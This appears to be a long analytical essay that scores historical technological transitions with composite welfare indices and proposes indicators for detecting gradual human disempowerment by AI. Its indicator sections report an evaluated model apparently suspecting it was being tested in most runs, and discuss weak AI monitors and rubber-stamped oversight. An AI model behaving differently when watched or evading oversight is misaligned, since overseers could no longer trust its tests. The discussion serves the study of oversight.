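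Nobody seems to have measured how common each view is. Williams repeats Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published it. Williams adds that handover is extremely unpopular with the public. Mowshowitz thinks that most AI companies and their leaders know this and have no better plan. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI. If he is right, a leader could sincerely value human control and still be on course to lose it.

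### The outcome variable behind each view

Each view implies a different outcome variable, and so a different verdict on the imagined country.

| View | Outcome variable | Has the country adapted? |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | How well people live, by income, health, safety and satisfaction (Barnett would add the welfare of AI systems) | Yes |
| Non-domination | How far people can overrule or replace whoever holds power over them | No, however well its rulers behave |
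| Agency | How far people can set goals beyond their own comfort and help to achieve them | No, or only partly if its rulers act on people's goals |
| Instrumental | Expected welfare over a long window, including the risk of losing it and the chance of recovery | Unknown until someone can estimate that risk |

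## Scoring the same transitions on every measure and combining the scores

Scoring past transitions by one view's outcome variable would not be enough for people who hold the other views, so the table below scores six transitions on all five measures. On output, health and political inclusion, a transition passes if the measure was better at the end of the window than at the start. On institutions, it passes if the main governing institutions lasted. On human control, it passes if people rather than machines made the collective decisions. An asterisk marks evidence that researchers dispute.

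| Transition | Output | Health | Political inclusion | Institutional survival | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early farming | Unknown per head; population grew over thousands of years | Fail, first farmers to Iron Age* | Fail where grain supported states, over thousands of years* | Unknown, no written records | Pass throughout |
| Cotton gin in the American South | Pass, 1790–1860 | Fail, men born 1830–60 (national figures)* | Fail, 1790–1860 | Pass to 1860, fail by 1865 | Pass throughout |
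| British industrialisation | Pass, 1780–1900; weak for wages to 1840* | Pass, 1838–1900; flat in large towns to 1870* | Pass, 1832–1928 | Pass, 1760–1900 | Pass throughout |
| Meiji Japan | Pass, 1870–1913 | Pass, 1870–1913 | Narrow pass, 1868–1913 | Fail, 1868–77 | Pass throughout |
| Soviet industrialisation | Pass, 1928–40 | Fail, 1928–33; pass, mid-1920s to late 1950s | Pass on paper, fail in effect, 1928–40 | Pass, 1928–40 | Pass throughout |
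| American electrification | Pass, 1900–50 | Pass, 1900–50 | Pass on average, fail for Black southerners, 1900–50 | Pass, 1900–50 | Pass throughout |

A small gain is enough to pass, and the table does not show how much better a society could have done with the same technology. The time windows also differ, because no single window suits both the first farmers and the Soviet planners, and several verdicts depend on the window chosen. The South's slave laws had survived the cotton gin in 1860, but five years later slavery had been abolished. Japan passes on inclusion only because it went from having no elected parliament to having one in 1890, when about 1% of its people could vote.

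Every transition with usable figures passes on output, so a reader who looked only at output would conclude that societies always cope. They all pass on human control too, because no machine could have taken over.

### American electrification, 1900 to 1950

Electricity reached 8% of American homes in 1907, 68% in 1930 and 94% in 1950. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in factories in 1899 and about 80% thirty years later. Output per head more than doubled over the half-century, even though it fell by about a third in the Depression, when a quarter of the workforce was unemployed.

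Health improved even more steadily. According to Steckel's *Methods of Measuring the Standard of Living*, life expectancy at birth rose from 47.8 years in 1900 to 54.1 in 1920, 62.9 in 1940 and 68.2 in 1950. These figures skip 1918, when influenza cut life expectancy by about 12 years, but life expectancy recovered almost at once. Men born in 1900 grew to an average of 170.0 centimetres, and those born in 1950 to 177.3.

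Electricity probably explains only part of the rise in life expectancy. *The Human Development Index* (Crafts, 1996) reports that life expectancy rose by about 17 years in the United States between 1913 and 1950, and by about 20 years in both Finland and Japan, though Japan's income per head in 1950 was only a fifth of America's. Crafts estimated that income growth could explain only about a quarter of the fall in mortality in 16 advanced countries between 1870 and 1950. Most of the American gain would therefore probably have come even with slower growth, as long as cities still cleaned their water and doctors still learned about germs.

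The country's main institutions also lasted, and its government could still set a goal and reach it. In the mid-1930s only about one farm in ten had electricity, because private companies saw little profit in running lines to scattered farms. In 1935 the federal government set up an agency to lend money for rural lines, much of it to farmers' cooperatives. By 1950 nearly four farms in five had electricity.

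Political inclusion is the exception. In 1900 only four states let women vote on equal terms with men, and in 1920 the Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote nationwide. But between 1890 and 1908 the southern states adopted poll taxes, literacy tests and other rules designed to keep Black men from voting. In Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Most southern states also barred Black voters from the Democratic primary, the only election that mattered there, until the Supreme Court ruled against the practice in 1944. Around 1950 most Black adults in the South still could not vote.

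About 8 million Black people lived in the South in 1900, roughly a tenth of the national population. Women were about half of all adults, so the share of Americans who could vote rose a great deal despite the exclusion. A researcher who counted only legal rights would miss the exclusion almost entirely, because the Constitution had barred racial tests for voting since 1870 and the new rules did not mention race.

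Measures of health would also miss it. Life expectancy for Black Americans rose to about 61 years in 1950, from somewhere between 33 and 42 in 1900, when records were poor. White Americans still lived about eight years longer, but the gap had probably narrowed. One reason is that clean water was hard to restrict by race. The economic historian Werner Troesken argued that southern cities extended water mains and sewers to Black districts partly because typhoid there could spread to white ones. Black residents therefore got cleaner water even without votes, but southern states could still segregate and underfund their schools.

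So the transition that scores best in modern American history still fails on one measure for a tenth of the people. Whether it counts as a success overall depends on the method for combining the scores.

### The Human Development Index

A composite index is one number made from several measures by a stated rule and stated weights. The best known is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It combines length of life, education and income. Prados de la Escosura (2021), in *Augmented human development in the age of globalization*, sets out the current version. Each measure becomes a score between 0 and 1:

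score = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

The HDI is the geometric mean of the three scores, which means multiplying them and taking the cube root:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Life expectancy is scored on a scale from 20 to 85 years. The education score is the average of the years of school adults have completed, divided by 15, and the years a child can expect, divided by 18. The income scale runs from $100 to $75,000 per person in 2011 dollars. The formula uses the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds about 0.10 to the income score, whether a country starts at $1,000 or $20,000.

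Take a country with a life expectancy of 65, adults with 7.5 years of school, children who can expect 12, and an income of $7,500. It scores 0.69 for health, 0.58 for education and 0.65 for income, which gives it an HDI of 0.64.

Crafts extended the index back to 1870 using an earlier version of it, which took the ordinary average of the three scores. In 1870, the United States scored 0.317 for life expectancy, 0.607 for education and 0.435 for income, an average of 0.453. These estimates cover three of the countries in the table of transitions.

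| Country | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.493 | 0.717 | 0.850 |
| United States | 0.453 | 0.730 | 0.851 |
| Japan | 0.151 | 0.372 | 0.595 |

All three countries did well by this index. Britain and the United States tied in 1950 even though American income per head was 40% higher, because this version of the index gave very little weight to income above a threshold. Norway was just behind at 0.844, with about half the American income per head.

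Any such index contains exchange rates between its components, which its users may never notice. Crafts calculated that, for incomes below the threshold, raising annual income by $15.56 added as much to the index as raising life expectancy by 0.18 years. One more year of life expectancy therefore counted for about as much as $86 of annual income. Nobody had argued for that rate, which followed from the choice of minimum and maximum values.

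The switch to a geometric mean in 2010 changed these exchange rates but didn't make them easier to defend. The economist Martin Ravallion calculated that the income value the new index placed on a year of life was up to 17,000 times higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. He complained that, by this logic, the best way to promote human development would be to lengthen lives in rich countries. Defenders reply that the ratio only reflects how little extra income does for people who already have plenty.

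Crafts also found that countries' ranks on the HDI closely matched their ranks on GDP per head, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 in the four years he compared. The HDI has no political component, so the American figure for 1950 would have been the same even if every Black southerner had been able to vote.

### Ranking by income, health and rights

In 1992 the economists Partha Dasgupta and Martin Weale compared countries on political and civil rights as well as income, life expectancy, infant mortality and literacy. To avoid converting years of life into dollars or freedoms, they ranked the countries on each measure separately and added up the ranks, a method voting theorists call the Borda count.

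A drawback of adding up ranks is that the order of two countries can depend on which other countries are on the list. Suppose A is richer and more literate than B, while B has better political rights. With only these two on the list, A's ranks add up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B's to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so A ranks first. Now add two countries that are poorer and less literate than both, with political rights between B's and A's. A falls to fourth on rights, which raises its total to 6, while B's total stays at 5, so B now ranks ahead of A.

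| Rank on | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Literacy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Political rights | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total (lower is better) | 6 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

B is now ahead of A, though neither country has changed. Ranks also don't show how far apart countries are, so a country that has just lost the rule of law may fall by only one place.

In 1997 Crafts applied Dasgupta and Weale's index to Britain and other western European countries during the industrial revolution. By this index, as by the HDI, British living standards clearly improved from one benchmark year to the next. Horrell (2000), in *Living Standards in Britain 1900-2000*, calculated both indices for the twentieth century and found progress over the century, though some of the underlying indicators began to fall after 1980.

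Dasgupta's rankings also follow income closely, and Engerman doubted that policymakers could learn much from them that they hadn't already learned from income. But this objection is weaker when the purpose is to judge the past. Slave states and dictatorships can grow quickly, and a measure of rights is most likely to change the judgment in those cases.

### An index with a freedom component

Prados de la Escosura argues that without freedom an index of human development becomes just another measure of basic needs. Threats from totalitarian countries had discouraged earlier attempts to add it to the HDI. His own index covers up to 162 countries from 1870 to 2015 and gives equal weight to four scores:

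index = (health × education × income × liberal democracy)^(1/4)

The democracy score comes from V-Dem and combines the electoral index with protections such as independent courts. Prados de la Escosura also changed how the health and education scores work. In the HDI, ten more years of life add 0.15 to the health score at any level. With his formula, going from 30 years to 40 adds about 0.05, while going from 70 to 80 adds about 0.26. He justifies this by arguing that longer lives have also been healthier, though the evidence begins only in 1990. The formula is an awkward choice for judging early industrialisation because it gives the least weight to saving infants in poor countries, which produced most of the gains.

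The world average rose 5.3-fold, from 0.077 in 1870 to 0.409 in 2015. With an ordinary average of the same four scores, it rose only 3.4-fold. Six other specifications that Prados de la Escosura tried gave increases of about fourfold to eightfold. All of these formulas show progress, but the amount depends heavily on which one is used.

Surprisingly, human development made large gains around the world between 1914 and 1950, mostly through longer lives and more schooling, even though wars and trade barriers slowed economic growth. After 1950, incomes grew faster than the rest of the index. Longer lives contributed most to the index's gains until 1970, and political and civil liberties contributed most after that.

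The regional figures can be compared with the table of transitions. Japan's index nearly doubled, from 0.087 in 1870 to 0.172 in 1913. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together, the index rose from 0.301 in 1900 to 0.469 in 1950. In Russia it rose about 15% during collectivisation, from 0.089 in 1929 to 0.102 in 1938. The famine fell between those two dates, so the index does not reflect it. In western Europe the index fell from 0.308 to 0.300 over the same nine years, presumably because Germany, Austria and Spain lost their democracies.

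Russia also shows how strongly a geometric mean responds when one score is close to zero. The index rose from 0.228 in 1985 to 0.377 in 1995, its largest jump in the series, even though output fell by more than a third in the early 1990s and life expectancy fell by several years. The index's rise required the product of the four scores to grow about 7.5-fold, and nearly all of that growth must have come from freer elections and a freer press. Many Russians remember those years as a disaster. They may weigh the components differently, or think the new freedoms gave them little influence.

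### Welfare measured in consumption

Economists have tried to take the weights from people's own preferences instead of choosing them. Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, ask how much consumption someone would give up, or need to receive, to be as well off in one society as in another. The person does not know in advance whether they would be rich or poor there, or how long they would live. Their measure combines consumption, leisure, length of life and inequality. In a simplified form, the change in welfare from an old society to a new one is:

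ln(welfare ratio) = (change in life expectancy ÷ old life expectancy) × u + ln(new consumption ÷ old consumption) + change in the value of leisure − ½ × change in inequality

Here u is the value of a year of life in the new society, on a scale where 0 is no better than being dead and a 1% rise in consumption adds about 0.01. Inequality, measured as the variance of the logarithm of consumption, lowers welfare because people would pay something to avoid the risk of ending up poor.

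Suppose consumption rises by 50% while life expectancy falls from 40 years to 36, and leisure and inequality stay the same. If u is 5, the right-hand side is −0.1 × 5 + 0.405 = −0.095, and welfare falls by about 9%. If u is 3, it is +0.105, and welfare rises by about 11%. The results differ only because of u, which reflects how much people value being alive. Researchers have to estimate it from evidence such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

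Jones and Klenow find that welfare follows GDP per head closely across countries, but that the differences between the two are often large. Western Europe is much closer to the United States in welfare than in income. Many developing countries are further behind in welfare than in income because of shorter lives and greater inequality in much of Africa and Latin America, according to an earlier summary of *Beyond GDP?*.

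The measure captures periods of change poorly because, like life expectancy, it treats the conditions of a single year as lasting a lifetime. Jones and Klenow acknowledge this weakness in the appendix to *Beyond GDP?*. The measure also has no term for votes or control. Someone could add one by asking what people would pay to keep their vote, but a single vote almost never decides an election, so they might offer almost nothing even if losing elections altogether would be a disaster.

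### English workers from 1760 to 1850

Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong (2021), in *Optimism or pessimism?*, applied this method to English workers, using real wages, life expectancy, working hours and income inequality. They found that welfare in 1850 was only 22% higher than in 1760, about a fifth less than the improvement in GDP per head. Welfare fell by about 0.3% a year until 1800, then rose by almost 0.7% a year.

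Gallardo Albarrán (2022), in *Industrialization, health and human welfare*, breaks down the change in welfare. Before 1800, a five-year rise in life expectancy more than made up for real wages falling by almost 0.3% a year, but longer hours and greater inequality turned that gain into a loss. Annual working time rose from roughly 2,500 to 3,200 hours over the whole period, equivalent to more than two extra hours a day in a 300-day working year. After 1800, hours and inequality levelled off and wages rose. Over the full ninety years, better health added more to welfare than higher pay did.

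The HDI and Dasgupta and Weale's index both show steady improvement over the same years because they include the longer lives but not the longer hours or the inequality.

The fall before 1800 is less certain than the rise after it. In Allen's series, real wages grew by 0.39% a year between 1760 and 1800 instead of falling. If wages enter the composite in the same way as consumption in the formula above, using Allen's figure would turn the yearly loss of 0.3% into a gain of about 0.4%. The starting date also matters. In an earlier paper covering 1781 to 1851, *A composite perspective on British living standards during the Industrial Revolution*, Gallardo Albarrán (2016) found that welfare rose throughout, first because of better health and then, from the 1810s, because of better wages.

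GDP also misleads when working hours change. It overstated the gain to workers while hours were rising. After 1870 hours fell, and Crafts (1997), in *The Human Development Index and changes in standards of living*, found that in 16 advanced economies shorter hours added even more to growth than longer lives did, so GDP seriously understates the improvement in those years.

### When one component collapses

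None of these indices includes human control. Suppose one did, and a society's scores for output, health and control started at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. After a transition they are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. People are richer and healthier but have lost nearly all their say over what happens.

| | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and health only, ordinary average | 0.45 | 0.80 | Large improvement |
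| All three, ordinary average | 0.57 | 0.57 | No change |
| All three, geometric mean | 0.54 | 0.40 | Worse |
| Lowest score, which must stay at 0.3 or above | 0.4 | 0.1 | Fail |

The ordinary average does not change because the gains of 0.5 and 0.2 cancel the loss of 0.7. This average treats the components as perfect substitutes, so enough money can make up for losing anything else. The geometric mean falls because it depends on the proportional change in each component, and control has fallen to an eighth of its old level while output has only a little more than doubled.

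Even with a geometric mean, a low score on one measure does not guarantee an overall failure. If control had fallen to 0.28 instead of 0.1, the geometric mean would have risen from 0.54 to 0.56, even though people had lost about two-thirds of their control. The transition would have counted as a failure only under the floor of 0.3.

A floor works like Ashby's limits on essential variables and is just as hard to set for a society, since no one knows below what level of control a society can no longer recover. Checking only the floor also misses progress below it. A country that raised its inclusion score from 0.05 to 0.25 would fail, and so would one that let its score fall from 0.9 to 0.25. A rule for judging transitions therefore needs to compare the starting and final scores as well as check the floor.

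### Leaving the scores uncombined

Amartya Sen argued that it is often more honest to leave a ranking incomplete than to complete it with arbitrary weights. In such a ranking, which mathematicians call a partial ordering, one situation is better than another only if it is at least as good on every measure that matters and better on at least one. If some measures improve and others get worse, the two situations are unranked. A technological transition would therefore count as a success only if nothing important got worse.

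The rule needs no weights, and a large gain in output can't offset a loss elsewhere. But it usually gives no answer. If each measure is equally likely to improve or get worse, independently of the others, three measures all move the same way 25% of the time, five about 6% of the time, and ten about 0.2%. Someone who wants to avoid a verdict can therefore make one less likely by adding measures.

Only two of the six transitions pass this test, and only on generous readings. British industrialisation passes if the period measured extends to 1900 or later, and American electrification passes if national averages are enough. Meiji Japan is unranked because its reformers abolished the old order, though few people would count that against it. If a measure can get worse without anyone minding, it should probably have been left off the list or replaced with a different one, such as whether Japan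 kept a working government.

People can settle some of the unranked cases without agreeing on exact weights. In the invented example, suppose that output and health have equal weights and people disagree only about how much weight to give control. The society got worse if control has more than a third of the total weight, and improved if it has less. People who all put control somewhere between 40% and 60% can therefore agree that the society got worse without settling on a precise figure. Sen favoured this approach of accepting the rankings that hold across the whole range of weights people consider reasonable.

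The test is much harder to pass when it applies to groups instead of national averages. Engerman points out that comparing two situations is difficult unless every individual is better off or the gainers actually compensate the losers. In Britain nobody compensated the handloom weavers. In the United States, Black men in Alabama and Virginia lost the vote under state constitutions adopted in 1901 and 1902, during the period in which the country as a whole passes the test. None of the six transitions was a success for every person, and probably no large technological change ever has been. A usable rule has to allow some losses, so it also has to specify which losses no gain elsewhere can excuse.

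## Which measures would reveal gradual disempowerment by AI

A society can refuse to accept a loss only if it can tell the loss is happening. Historians can date the disfranchisement of Black men in Alabama and Virginia to 1901 and 1902 because politicians wrote it into new constitutions. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence to AI, might happen without any such document, and several of the usual measures of success could keep improving meanwhile.

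### Why economies and states serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because neither can run without people's work. Whoever is in charge therefore has to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing to work. In their example, farmers, drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mostly for their own benefit, and the customer can pay for it mainly because somebody needs the customer's work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and pay for work about 60%, so people account for most spending and most production.

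States also depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the policing and paperwork, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this dependence may do more than elections to keep states serving people, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a state without it.

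Gradual disempowerment can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. A firm replaces its workers because its rivals have done so, and a government automates its army because other governments have. Remedies can also move the problem somewhere else. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they rely for their income on a state that no longer needs them.

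The historical evidence for this mechanism is mixed. Rulers of grain states and American slaveowners needed people's work and gave them no say, so dependence alone is not enough, and it may not always be necessary. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, whose work they no longer need, partly because pensioners vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, so their case does not show whether votes would be enough if nobody's work were needed.

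### How the five measures would move

The table shows how the five measures would probably change under relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

| Measure | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Output per head | Rises, perhaps very fast | Can keep rising |
| Length of life | Rises | Falls |
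| Political inclusion | Everyone can still vote, but votes change less | Votes change almost nothing, if elections continue |
| Institutional survival | Names and rules last, but function changes | Names and rules may still last |
| Human control | Falls | Close to zero |

Under relative disempowerment, crime and corruption might fall and public services might improve. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. Culture could follow the same pattern. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, though those cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

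Oil states roughly illustrate the political side of disempowerment. *Position* says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments do not need their taxes. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are well off by world standards but have little say in government. Their situation is closer to relative disempowerment.

Output has been a fair proxy for welfare because growth required workers, and employers had to pay them. In Allen's account, British wages caught up with output because the new machines still required workers. If growth no longer required workers, people would share in it only through ownership and government payments. Output could then double every ten years while the share that people consume shrinks.

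| Year | Output | Share that people consume | What people consume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| 10 | 200 | 45% | 90 |
| 20 | 400 | 25% | 100 |
| 30 | 800 | 10% | 80 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 4% | 64 |
| 50 | 3,200 | 1% | 32 |

The rest of the output goes into data centres, power stations and trade between automated firms. For the first 20 years, people consume more each year, so anyone tracking living standards would see steady progress. By year 50, output has grown 32-fold and people consume less than half of what they did at the start. The share of output that people consume would have given a warning in the first decade, though an ambiguous one, because a low share can also result from investment that benefits people. Chinese households have consumed only about 40% of their country's output for years, largely because China invests so much, and much of that investment went into homes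 and railways that people use.

Wages could mislead in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow while AI can do only some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Rising wages early on would therefore be weak evidence that people were safe.

### Why health would give a late warning

Absolute disempowerment would eventually lower life expectancy. This might happen because AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or because firms stop maintaining the supply chains that only people need. Life expectancy falls quickly once many people are dying, as it did in the Soviet famine of 1933. But it would still give a late warning, because people start to die only after they have lost their wages, most of their savings and whatever leverage they had over the government. Until then, AI-designed medicines might be pushing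 life expectancy to record levels. Adult height would give an even later warning, since children who go hungry take years to grow up.

Prices should change before death rates do. Kulveit and colleagues expect the first sign to be rising costs for goods that take a lot of land or energy to make, even while entertainment and advice become almost free. A statistics office could track the hours of ordinary work, or the share of a typical income, needed to pay for food, rent and heating. But planning rules and growing cities also raise rents, so the office would have to find out who was outbidding tenants.

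### Four requirements for an indicator

A useful indicator of gradual disempowerment should meet four requirements:

- It moves before the loss is irreversible.
- It distinguishes help from displacement.
- It has a historical baseline.
- It is hard to game.

Timing matters because the decline may be subtle. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not notice small losses of human control until people have already ceded authority. Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding it as an open research problem. Changes can also be so fast that an annual statistic could miss most of them. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports figures from a letter by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to the letter, AI led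 26% of the research and development at Anthropic in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

Distinguishing help from displacement is harder. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed metrics only count how much people use AI. Heavy use may leave people more able to do what they want, for example if AI writes all their code. The post suggests interviewing people who use AI in a given job, asking whether they can predict what a system will do, and checking whether they merely "rubber-stamp" its decisions. Rubber-stamping is easy to test by sending a human overseer some cases that should be rejected and counting how many they approve.

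Indicators need a baseline because a number is hard to interpret unless readers know its normal range. People may game any indicator that affects regulation or reputation, and AI systems may too. According to Faisal, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being examined in 85% of runs, so its behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

### Six candidate indicators

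The table rates six indicators against these requirements. The ratings are judgements, and the reasons follow.

| Indicator | Early? | Help or displacement? | Baseline? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Partly | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| AI's share of GDP | Partly | No | No | No |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Yes | Partly | Little | No |
| Share of public revenue from taxes on work | Partly | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
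| Human share of decisive coalitions | Yes, on paper | Partly | Always 100% | No |
| Ability to return decisions to people | Yes, if tested often | Yes | Little | Partly |

The labour share has the best historical record, with British estimates going back to the eighteenth century. If AI replaces workers across the economy, the labour share should fall further than it ever has. But it also falls for other reasons, such as the growing market power of firms. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share in business outside farming at 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Much of that decline came in the 2000s, well before workers began using AI chatbots. The 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite comes from a broader series, so comparing the two figures would suggest a fall that didn't happen. The labour share also doesn't show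 whether the remaining income went to human shareholders or to firms that AI systems run.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from both labour and capital. National accounts have no such category, and a firm could easily record the same work as software, as consulting or as the output of the employee who typed the request. Falling prices would also distort the figure. If AI systems do ten times as much work at a twentieth of the price, spending on them halves. Investment is easier to count. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) puts corporate investment in AI at $252.3 billion in 2024, though this may be very different from the value of what AI produces. The paper concludes that no single indicator captures an economy of AI agents, and combines investment with firms' use of AI, robot numbers, electricity demand and job forecasts.

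Unsupervised AI spending is the money that AI systems spend without a person approving each purchase. It measures influence more directly than GDP does because it depends on who makes the decisions. But it can overstate how much influence people have lost, since a shopper who gives an AI agent a budget and can cancel it at any time has given up little. A larger problem is that a company can reduce its unsupervised spending to zero by having an employee click "approve" on everything. Auditors could help detect this by slipping in bad purchases. If a firm's approvers pass 90% of them, most of its supervised spending is unsupervised in practice.

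Companies may also use AI systems as overseers, and auditors can test those in the same way. The AI Security Institute gave GPT-6.2 Astra transcripts with known safety violations to review. It missed violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the reviewed model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). More information made this reviewer worse, so the number of documents an overseer receives is a poor measure of how well it oversees.

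The share of public revenue that comes from taxes on work is meant to measure how much a government needs its workers. In 2024, income and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, though some of the income tax fell on dividends and capital gains. Governments keep good records of their revenue and have little reason to falsify them. But some states in the historical baseline hardly taxed wages. When Britain gave many urban workers the vote in 1867, it raised most of its revenue from duties on goods such as tea, sugar and beer. Workers paid those duties when they bought the goods, so the indicator should probably include taxes on what workers buy.

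This indicator also gets worse when governments adopt one of the proposed remedies. *Position* proposes taxing AI tokens soon, before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. But the more money the tax raised, the less a government would need the country's workers. Whether that did harm would depend on who controlled the money. If it went into a fund that only voters could release, for example, the government would have a new reason to answer to them.

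RAND researchers proposed measuring the human share of decisive coalitions, which would reveal AI systems gaining formal votes long before people lost all of theirs. That share has been 100% throughout history, so any fall would stand out. But organisations can keep it at 100% by leaving people in their positions while AI systems write the options they choose from. The measure also counts all humans alike, so it would miss a future in which five people used AI to rule everyone else. Some critics of Kulveit and colleagues think that outcome is more likely than one in which nobody has power.

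### Whether people could take decisions back

Low human influence is less dangerous if people can raise it again. Sienicki and Sienicki represent effective human agency as a number between 0 and 1. A country at 0.3 that could return to 0.8 within a year is in a much better position than one stuck at 0.3, but both would have the same score.

Organisations could test directly whether they can still work without AI. A tax office might switch off its AI systems for a week each year and count how many returns its staff can process. If they manage 60% of the normal number in the first year and 15% in the fifth, the office is losing its ability to work without AI, however accurate the AI has become. An organisation that uses AI only to help its staff would keep more of that ability, so this test distinguishes help from displacement better than the other five indicators do.

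There is little history to compare the results with, but unplanned outages provide some. In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down the computers of Ireland's health service. Staff went back to pen and paper, hospitals cancelled many appointments, and restoring the systems took about four months. The service kept going partly because staff still knew how to work without computers. If a similar attack happened 20 years later, there might be no staff left who knew how to do that.

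Such drills are expensive, and managers could stage them in a quiet week or keep a few skilled people just to pass them. They also test only whether people could do the work, not whether whoever controls the AI would let them or whether a whole country could switch at once. A country could pass every drill and still have no lawful way to remove an AI system that a powerful company wanted to keep.

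### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of disempowerment in actual use of AI, looks at individual people. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what someone values, the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

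A small Claude model first screened out conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales. Reality distortion includes confirming a user's delusions. Value judgement distortion includes telling users who in their lives is good or bad, and action distortion includes writing messages to a partner that the user sends word for word. Anthropic summarises the rates:

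| Potential for | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement distortion | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | About 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations on each scale. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one scale, compared with under 1% for software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion.

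They also looked for signs that harm had followed. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that did not fit their values. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted and made comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

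In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate and severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why. Claude may have changed, more vulnerable people may have started using it, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. Users rated these conversations more favorably than average. Those who seemed to have acted on false beliefs also gave ratings above the average, while those who had acted against their values gave ratings below it. These ratings are a reason not to rely on self-reports, which the forum post suggests as one sign of disempowerment.

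The exact rates are uncertain, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for reality distortion, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the reported cases. The study also covers one company's product for one week and treats each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether a person comes to rely on Claude over several months.

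Even if the study's figures were perfectly accurate, they would measure something different from gradual disempowerment. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and scored close to zero, because a programmer who asks for working code and gets it has not been misled. Yet programming is among the jobs that AI is changing fastest, and these rates might not change even if AI replaced every programmer. The study's definition also excludes most loss of skill. By that definition, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no worse off. But a society's ability to take decisions back depends on some people keeping such skills.

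Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two kinds of disempowerment could be connected. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams mostly accept what the AI proposes, more and more of a society's work will reflect values that nobody in it holds. Testing this would require following organisations over several years, because single chats don't show which teams outcompete others.

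### Critics of the scenario

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society whose members passively watch it slide towards disaster. In their scenario, feedback only makes things worse, but people have historically organised against technologies that hurt them. Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters. Workers whose jobs AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Countries also differ, since the European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers and the Communist Party in China can restrict AI when it wants to. A loss of influence that is both global and permanent therefore looks less likely.

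Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict in their scenario, but goes too far in claiming that they leave out corrective feedback. They consider regulation, taxes and protest, but argue that each would weaken as people became less necessary, and that AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew. They also expect countries that hold back on AI to fall behind, so the most powerful states would be those where citizens had the least power.

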